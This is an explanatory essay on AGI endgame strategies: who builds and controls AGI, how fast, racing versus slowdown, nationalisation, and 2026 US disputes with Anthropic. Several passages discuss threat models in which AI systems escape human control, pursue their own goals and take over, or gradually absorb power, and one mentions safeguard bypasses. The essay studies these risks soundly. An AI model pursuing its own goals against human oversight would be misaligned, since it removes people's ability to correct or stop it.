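# Endgame strategies for AGI: who should build it, who should control it, and how fast, when companies and governments compete

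## The competitors and the choices an endgame strategy must make

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and the United States and China are competing over it. An endgame strategy is a plan for the final stage of that competition. It covers who develops the decisive systems, how fast, under whose authority, and when anyone may use them.

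In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a lead that nobody else could resist, and what would follow if it did. No company then had anything close to such a system. By 2026, companies and governments were making their own plans. *When AI builds itself*, published in June by Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, included the conditions under which the company would slow down. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release, and a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body to test them. In October, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president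 and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

### The terms

AGI has never had a settled definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), notes that most definitions describe a system that does tasks that matter, at or above human level, over a general range and with some autonomy. A useful picture is the "drop-in virtual worker", which an employer could put into any job done at a computer, such as bookkeeping one month and legal research the next. Other definitions are cruder. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* cites OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI by a $100 billion financial threshold for OpenAI.

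The loose definition of AGI affects which policies people favour. In the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Readers would want very different policies depending on which forecast they accepted. When the research organisation RAND put participants through simulated AGI crises, their advice depended on how they defined AGI and on whether they saw an advantage in moving first, according to Predd, Chessen and Smith in *Infinite Potential* (2025).

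Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A system that did decades of scientific research in a few months would qualify. AGI may quickly become superintelligence, because the owner of one expert-level system can run many copies of it day and night, at speeds no human team could match. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought the AGI stage was so unstable that the scenarios they developed in *AI National Security Scenarios* skip straight to superintelligence.

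On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents and communications, according to Compton in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A federal "super intelligence" policy may therefore concern quite ordinary AI, although the technical term is much narrower.

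Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. In an example from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, cited in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), one version of Claude would design, build and train the next without human involvement. This is not happening yet. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but people still chose most of the problems. If AI did begin to improve itself this way, Anthropic expects the speed of improvement to depend on the supply of computing power, or on how quickly the systems found ways to use it better.

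A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If one company has a system in January that can run a research project unaided, and its nearest rival gets there in July, the lead is six months. The faster AI is improving, the larger the gap in ability that a six-month lead represents. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, a leader ahead by *L* months can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the follower can. On the older trend that Anthropic cites, a doubling every seven months, a six-month lead means tasks about 1.8 times as long. On the roughly four-month doubling it reported in June, the same lead means tasks about 2.8 times as long.

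A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is superiority large enough to dominate all rivals, even if they combine. A state would have one if its AI let it find and disable every rival's nuclear forces at once, with no fear of retaliation. James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, doubts that AGI could make this possible. Many large advantages are not decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

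### Two races at once

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead among the companies, followed by Meta, which owns Facebook, and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reported that Musk conceded in November 2026 that SpaceX could not compete with its AI rivals, even as two of them, Anthropic and Google, were paying it billions for computing power. A company can therefore fall behind in AI and still supply its competitors. Competing is also expensive. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all moving toward selling shares to the public, according to AsiaOne's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026).

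AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast in story form, named DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as strong Chinese AGI projects. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, now belongs on the list.

The second race is between the American and Chinese governments. In September, Trump said the United States would not slow down because "we're leading China by a lot", and that the country in the lead should not open its technology to the other. He was speaking just after a three-day summit in Washington with President Xi Jinping (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Both leaders had rebuffed calls from within the American AI industry for a slower pace (Al Jazeera, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). They did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), a modest step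 that gives each government someone to call when a system goes wrong.

Companies compete for customers, capital, researchers and chips, while states compete for military and economic power. The competition between states may itself be several contests. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre counted five races between the United States and China alone. As Kreps pointed out, commercial developers now do much of the most advanced work, and their timelines and incentives can diverge from their governments', so a corporate misstep could start an escalation that no government chose.

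The two races collided at Anthropic in June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the company had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, and how the Commerce Department ordered it that same month to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Within a few weeks, an American company can thus both help its government compete and lose customers because of that competition.

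A policy that slows one race, whether between companies or between countries, can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. If American companies agreed to slow down, Chinese laboratories would have no obligation to do the same. A government could end the race at home by merging its companies into one national project, but its rival might see the merger as a bid for dominance. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would work only if each government could make its own companies comply. The current American administration, however, prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised when the White House announced an industry accord in September (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

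### Who could hold control at the end

The most complete survey of possible endings comes from a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa, where about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met with the backing of the Canadian government and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote it up, varied three things: how far AI capabilities get by 2030 (five paths, from a stall to superintelligence), whether people can control the systems, and whether the frontier has many actors, a few or only one. Of the 30 resulting combinations, they developed five, chosen for being difficult and neglected, so the selection doesn't indicate which outcomes are likely.

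If people can control superintelligence, a single company or a single government might hold it. In practice, a company could mean a chief executive and a few colleagues, with a government that leaves them alone or does what they want. A government would probably hold it through its executive branch and its military. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suspect that this distinction would not last, because whichever faction controlled the first superintelligence would probably end up controlling both the state and the AI companies.

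The third possibility is a coalition, in which several governments would run the system jointly through an international body. The case for it depends more on military force than on goodwill. Within a single country, no one could stop a faction that controlled both the army and the strongest AI. In a joint body, members with their own armies could threaten to retaliate if one of them tried to seize the system.

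Several rivals might also reach superintelligence at about the same time and hold one another in balance. The rivals could be five companies, two American, two Chinese and one from elsewhere, or they could be two state projects, one in Washington and one in Beijing. The balance might settle into a stable duopoly, since neither side could be confident of beating the other without terrible damage to itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the danger is greatest early on, before either side knows how its strength compares with the other's.

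The last possibility is that no human is in control, because the systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. This possibility deserves more weight than its place at the end suggests. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely" if it arrives soon, and they included the controllable versions because companies and policy makers are aiming for them. A strategy that addresses only which humans should be in charge assumes that humans can keep control, which is the hardest part.

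Whether AGI ends up with one holder or several depends partly on whether the leader keeps its lead. Followers can catch up through theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), open release, or distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. A leader could pull far ahead through automated AI research, especially if it has a great deal of computing power, or through tight security, chip restrictions, forced mergers, or sabotage of competitors. Governments can change many of these factors. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sorts eight futures by a similar variable, how centralised development is. Decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China, in "Cold War 2", while centralised development puts the United States ahead in "The New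 '90s". RAND's summary also mentions "The Corked Bottle", in which a large-scale malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

### The four choices

Every strategy must specify who builds AGI: today's companies, a national project, a joint project of several states, a wide field of developers, or, past some limit, nobody.

An endgame strategy must also settle how fast to develop AGI. The options range from racing, to pacing (deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping), to halting until stated conditions are met. Kreps argues that the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and may strike or escalate out of fear, so it would be safer to move quickly and openly. Brundage responds that competing on speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but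 Kreps concedes that a race gives each side reasons to hide its progress. Root (2026) modelled the US–China race as a game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that conditions for cooperation can appear once the players take into account dangers they share, such as misuse or systems with the wrong goals.

Whoever builds AGI need not be the one who controls it. Under soft nationalisation, for example, companies stay private and keep building while the state directs their work. The White House vetting plan would shift less authority to the state. Companies would keep building, and officials would help decide what they release to the public.

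A strategy must also address deployment, which includes internal use as well as public release. A company that uses a model for its own research has already deployed it in the sense that matters for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for internal use before outsiders had access. A rule that applied only from wide release would not cover this internal use. The hardest version of the choice is unilateral deployment, in which one actor decides to use a powerful system without the consent of others affected.

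A strategy does not have to make all of these choices. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States build up resilience and countermeasures against AI-enabled military threats, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two conditions that they think rival camps could all accept: people must keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and relations among competing powers must stay stable enough to make that possible. Most strategists commit to more than this, and their main positions follow.

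| Position | Who builds | How fast | Under whose authority | When to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the race and set terms from the lead | The leading companies, with their government's backing | Fast enough to stay ahead, perhaps spending some of the lead on safety near the end | The leader and its home government | When the leader judges the system safe enough, before a rival gets there |
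| Government-run development | One national project, or a shared project of several states | At a pace the state or states choose | The state, or the partner states jointly | On a government decision |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Companies and states on each side, short of a bid for dominance | As fast as rivals will tolerate | Each state over its own projects, under threat from the others | When the use would not provoke an attack |
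| Companies slow down together | The existing frontier companies | At a common pace below the maximum | The companies, with outside evaluators or a standards body | After shared safety tests |
| Verified US–China slowdown | Projects in both countries, within limits | Slowly enough for safety work to keep up, with checks on both sides | The two governments, by agreement | When a system meets the agreed conditions |
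| Halt superintelligence | Nobody beyond a set limit | No advance past the limit | States, through an enforced ban | Only after the conditions for lifting the ban hold |
| Many builders, no single endgame | Many companies, countries and open developers | At whatever pace competition and adoption produce | Dispersed among national laws, markets and users | Continually, on each builder's own decision |

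## The case for winning the race and setting terms from the lead

Supporters of winning the race usually agree that AGI is dangerous. But they expect somebody to build it anyway, and they think the first country to do so will gain enormous power, which a democracy would use better than a dictatorship. They also argue that a democracy with a secure lead could slow down for safety near the end without being overtaken, and could negotiate with its rivals from a stronger position.

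Two essays from 2024 gave the argument its present form. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay with a chapter called *The free world must prevail* on the contest with China. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

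### The argument

Many people who worry about AGI's risks still believe it is coming regardless. The physicist Max Tegmark, who disagrees with them, describes a camp within AI safety that regards superintelligence as inevitable and concludes that its own side should build it first. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, on assumptions that Kannegieter (2024) said needed more scrutiny. He also wanted the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, although he thought Chinese laboratories were well behind. As a precedent for catching up, he cited Google, which seemed beaten when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. The case for racing depends heavily on this assumption about China, because a country with no rival has little reason to hurry.

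Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by locating its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. The Gulf War doesn't support that last claim, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei accepts that nuclear deterrence might survive powerful AI, but thinks the stakes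 are too high to count on it.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear an authoritarian winner because an army of obedient machines would remove a check on dictators, perhaps permanently. Dictators now need soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants a system that can correct its mistakes. But obedient machines would remove the same check on the US government. Amodei concedes this, and ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors who might use it to seize power, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. He would still arm them, but would forbid uses such as mass domestic surveillance.

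With a two-year lead, Aschenbrenner wrote, the United States could pause for six months during recursive self-improvement, or move much of its computing power to alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend), but a two-month lead would leave it no margin. He rejected starting with a treaty because, if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could cheat in secret and win before the other responded. In his view, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

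Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He modeled this deal on nuclear non-proliferation, which he credits to American power. The precedent fits imperfectly, because the United States had long since lost its nuclear monopoly when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and it negotiated the treaty together with the Soviet Union.

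### What its holders want now

Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, Amodei's entente offers the bargain from the start, and to nearly everyone. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a widening circle of countries that supported its strategy. Amodei likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to give up competing and take the same terms. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

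In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* kept the coalition and added a good deal of regulation. Independent testers would assess the most capable models for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control, and governments could block unsafe ones. Coalition members would coordinate these rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression, while each kept authority over its own affairs. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. In his January essay, Amodei was still "generally a skeptic" about most international cooperation on AI, except on biological weapons, which dictators fear too. His later essays discuss pacing among companies.

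The Trump administration has adopted the goal of winning the race more fully than the plan for using a lead. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. Trump treats the American lead over China as a reason not to slow down, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan is to use a large lead to slow down safely and offer a deal. The administration does plan to take a little time for safety by vetting models before wide release, but it has not said how large a lead would be enough to take more.

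Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund focused on AI. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with what happened and found them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to treat AGI as a security emergency, but it loosened export controls and struck commercial deals.

### The instruments

Export controls restrict the scarcest input, the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Few firms can make either, and a rival that cannot buy them has less computing power for training and running models. Amodei calls refusing to sell them to China perhaps the most important single action available. His case depends on timing. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. In June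 he also backed two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

Aschenbrenner expected less from chip controls. He wrote in 2024 that China could already make chips good enough for the purpose, and that Huawei's cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Making the chips is a small part of the price of a data centre, so a determined government could pay the difference. On this view, controls make catching up slower and more expensive but don't prevent it. Supporters of selling chips argue that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Amodei compares this argument to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

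Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without the cost of developing it. Aschenbrenner also worried about stolen ideas, because he credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress and thought an insider could pass on the essentials in an hour-long call. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a priority operation by a leading state. Most estimates at the time put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a few months of quick fixes could close the gap.

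Advocates of racing also want more electricity and faster construction. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster would eventually need 100 gigawatts of power. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity hardly grew and new projects spent years in permitting. He wanted the data centres built on American soil rather than in dictatorships offering cheap financing. Amodei similarly warns that an undemocratic government hosting a large data centre could seize it and use the AI for its own ends.

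The offer to share benefits is meant to make joining the coalition more attractive than competing with it. In the June version, members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and could align their drug approvals so that new medicines reached patients sooner. The offer is less attractive if outsiders can get the same technology without joining. The administration's Action Plan is in tension with a strategy of denying rivals the technology, because it endorsed open-weight models, which anyone can download, including in China.

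### Would a faster race be steadier?

Kreps counts those open models as an advantage because they let other countries see what American developers can do. Her case for speed starts from the security dilemma, an idea she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, and does not depend on one side winning. When a state arms for its own protection, its neighbours can't tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they assume the worst and arm as well. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this kind of uncertainty between 1945 and 1962, as they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes the dilemma worse because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, where rivals can't count it as they could count missiles.

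Moving faster would shorten this period of guesswork, and Kreps expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use AGI to forecast how its rival would interpret the move and where it might lead to escalation. If both governments ran such simulations with shared methods, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. They could also track each other's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and energy use, without inspecting every model.

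The openness this requires may not suit China, as Kreps acknowledges, or the United States, if it follows Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down its laboratories. Locking them down protects a lead but hides the evidence that Kreps wants rivals to share. Kreps also expects AGI to be distant, which leaves a long period of ambiguity for acceleration to shorten. If AGI is only a few years away, that period will be short anyway, and acceleration gains much less.

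### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing defeats itself even if the racers' premises are true. If superintelligence would let its first owner overpower a nuclear state, every nuclear rival has a reason to attack the project before it finishes, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping to avoid a full war. Better security does not remove this problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the work may decide that force is its only option.

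They see three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, each with a problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide the project, but the construction and power use would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

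Even a country that survived the race would face two further dangers. The first is losing control of the AI. Rivals can usually keep pace with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to rise extremely fast, which is when a system would be hardest to control. The second is that, if the leader did keep control, a few officials or executives would hold a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over China. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark attacks the entente on similar grounds, saying it is against American security interests whatever one's ethics.

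Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four dangers besides takeover by misaligned AI: deliberate misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Alignment research directly addresses only takeover. Preventing a war or writing a law takes negotiation and public debate, which faster computers do little to speed up. Technical work also suffers, because if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

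Supporters of racing answer that slowing AI development would also slow technical safety work. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so alignment researchers need strong models to study, and advanced AI might do much of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but reply that it does not address the dangers that need a political response.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of game the states are playing. The numbers below are illustrative, so only their order within each column matters.

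| Outcome for one state | The racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is a state's better choice whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign lower payoffs to mutual racing, because it is dangerous, and to racing alone, because winning may not bring dominance. Even with their payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that a state can change what its rival does, through cooperation, deterrence or simply by not racing. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint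 and races only if it expects the other to race. With their numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a sensible government might race anyway. If American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence by building it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, with results they consider equally bad, they will build it. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, they would refrain. Aschenbrenner thinks no agreement could be that reliable while a few months might decide the outcome. Katzke and Futerman think one could, because a project large enough to matter would be hard to hide and neither side would want to restart the race.

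Much therefore depends on whether China would race against an America that held back. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away strong models. They feared that if America raced, China would decide it had to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise argues that his essay's talk of national survival helps to create the contest it describes. Trump and Xi have since both rebuffed calls for a slower pace, which makes it harder to hope that a race can be avoided. But neither leader has had to respond to real restraint by the other, so the rebuffs don't show what either would do if the other stopped.

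Aschenbrenner expected rivals to consider striking first, and he meant his deal partly to dissuade them. But he would offer it when American victory was certain, when China would have the strongest reason to attack. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to break it at will. Amodei's earlier and wider offer reduces this problem, although his coalition would also be seeking military superiority while it made the offer.

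### Holding a lead and spending it

The leader needs its lead both to keep the rival from winning and to make time for safety work, but the rival can use any time spent on safety to catch up. A six-month pause would leave a country that was 24 months ahead with an 18-month lead, but would put a country that was two months ahead four months behind. The leader must also estimate its lead from incomplete intelligence, knowing that an undetected theft may already have erased it. Aschenbrenner would have the leader pause during recursive self-improvement, when AI is advancing fastest and each month of delay shrinks the lead most.

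Using a lead to slow down also requires someone with the power to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a test showing a model to be dangerous is of little use if competitive pressure keeps its developer from holding the model back. There are already signs of that pressure. Brundage reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy allowing it to relax safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months.

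Those companies were mostly competing with one another. The United States might be two years ahead of China while its best laboratory is only two months ahead of the next American one. That laboratory couldn't use the national lead to pause for six months, because its domestic rivals would overtake it long before China did. For a pause to work, the companies would have to stop together, or the government would have to force them to stop.

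## The case for government-run development, national or shared

A government that ran AGI development itself could order a pause without first persuading rival companies to agree. Supporters of state control also argue that companies need the state's protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, control over it would arguably be more legitimate in the hands of a government that citizens can vote out than in those of a company's executives and shareholders.

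Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the laboratories to remain nominally private but work for the state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in three years under army command, but the commission's detailed recommendations would leave the companies involved in private hands. It wanted Congress to authorise multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating.

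### Degrees of state control

The lightest form of control is a contract, in which a government agency buys a company's models, attaches conditions to their use, and perhaps exchanges staff with the company. American procurement law already allows this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary scheme for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company can still refuse, but it risks losing the government as a customer.

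Under a full licensing system, a company would need the government's permission before it trained a very large model, released it or sold it abroad. The United States has no law that requires this for AI in general. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 comes closest, because it lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology goes to foreigners. In 2023, an executive order by President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the companies never had to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

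The US government could also compel companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other orders. He can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, so he might order cloud companies to reserve their best chips for one project. If the government took enough chips, nobody else could do a frontier training run, and the government would have a monopoly without buying any companies. Experts disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

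A merger would put the companies' researchers, chips and models into one project. The Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust suits if they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government supervises. That would help willing companies, but forcing unwilling ones together would probably take a new law. Congress gave President Woodrow Wilson power over wartime transport in 1916, and he used it to take over the railways in December 1917. The government ran them as one system until 1920.

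Full ownership is the hardest to impose. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress can authorise much more, as it did when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes, and the leading AI companies would be extremely expensive. It is easier to buy shares from a willing company, as the government did in 2025 when it bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

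Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in a 2024 paper on soft nationalisation that the US government was unlikely to move straight to owning AI companies. The group expected officials to add controls one at a time as new security concerns arose. This approach keeps private money and talent in the field and can begin under existing law. But nobody designs the system as a whole, a weakness that two disputes with Anthropic showed in 2026.

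### How Washington used its powers in 2026

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, using an authority it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. This put a $200 million contract in doubt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

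Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising them and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson said the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

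The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It does not let the Pentagon direct Anthropic's research or make the company supply Claude without limits, so it falls far short of nationalisation, but it does raise the penalty for refusing. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

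The second dispute was over the June order cutting off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived late in the afternoon on Friday 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, and it switched both off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

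Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He acted after Amazon warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

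The legal basis was new in two ways, according to Mayer Brown. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than just its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

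On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, under a list he could change at any time. Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

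In 18 days, the government gained a say over Anthropic's future releases without any new law. Anthropic objected largely to the procedure. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but its American staff could still have used both models to build the next ones. A government that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would need to control research and computing power as well as customer access.

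### A national project that could stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous. Above all, the project would have to be able to stop development. With no domestic rivals, it could set one threshold for stopping that applied to everyone working on AGI in the country.

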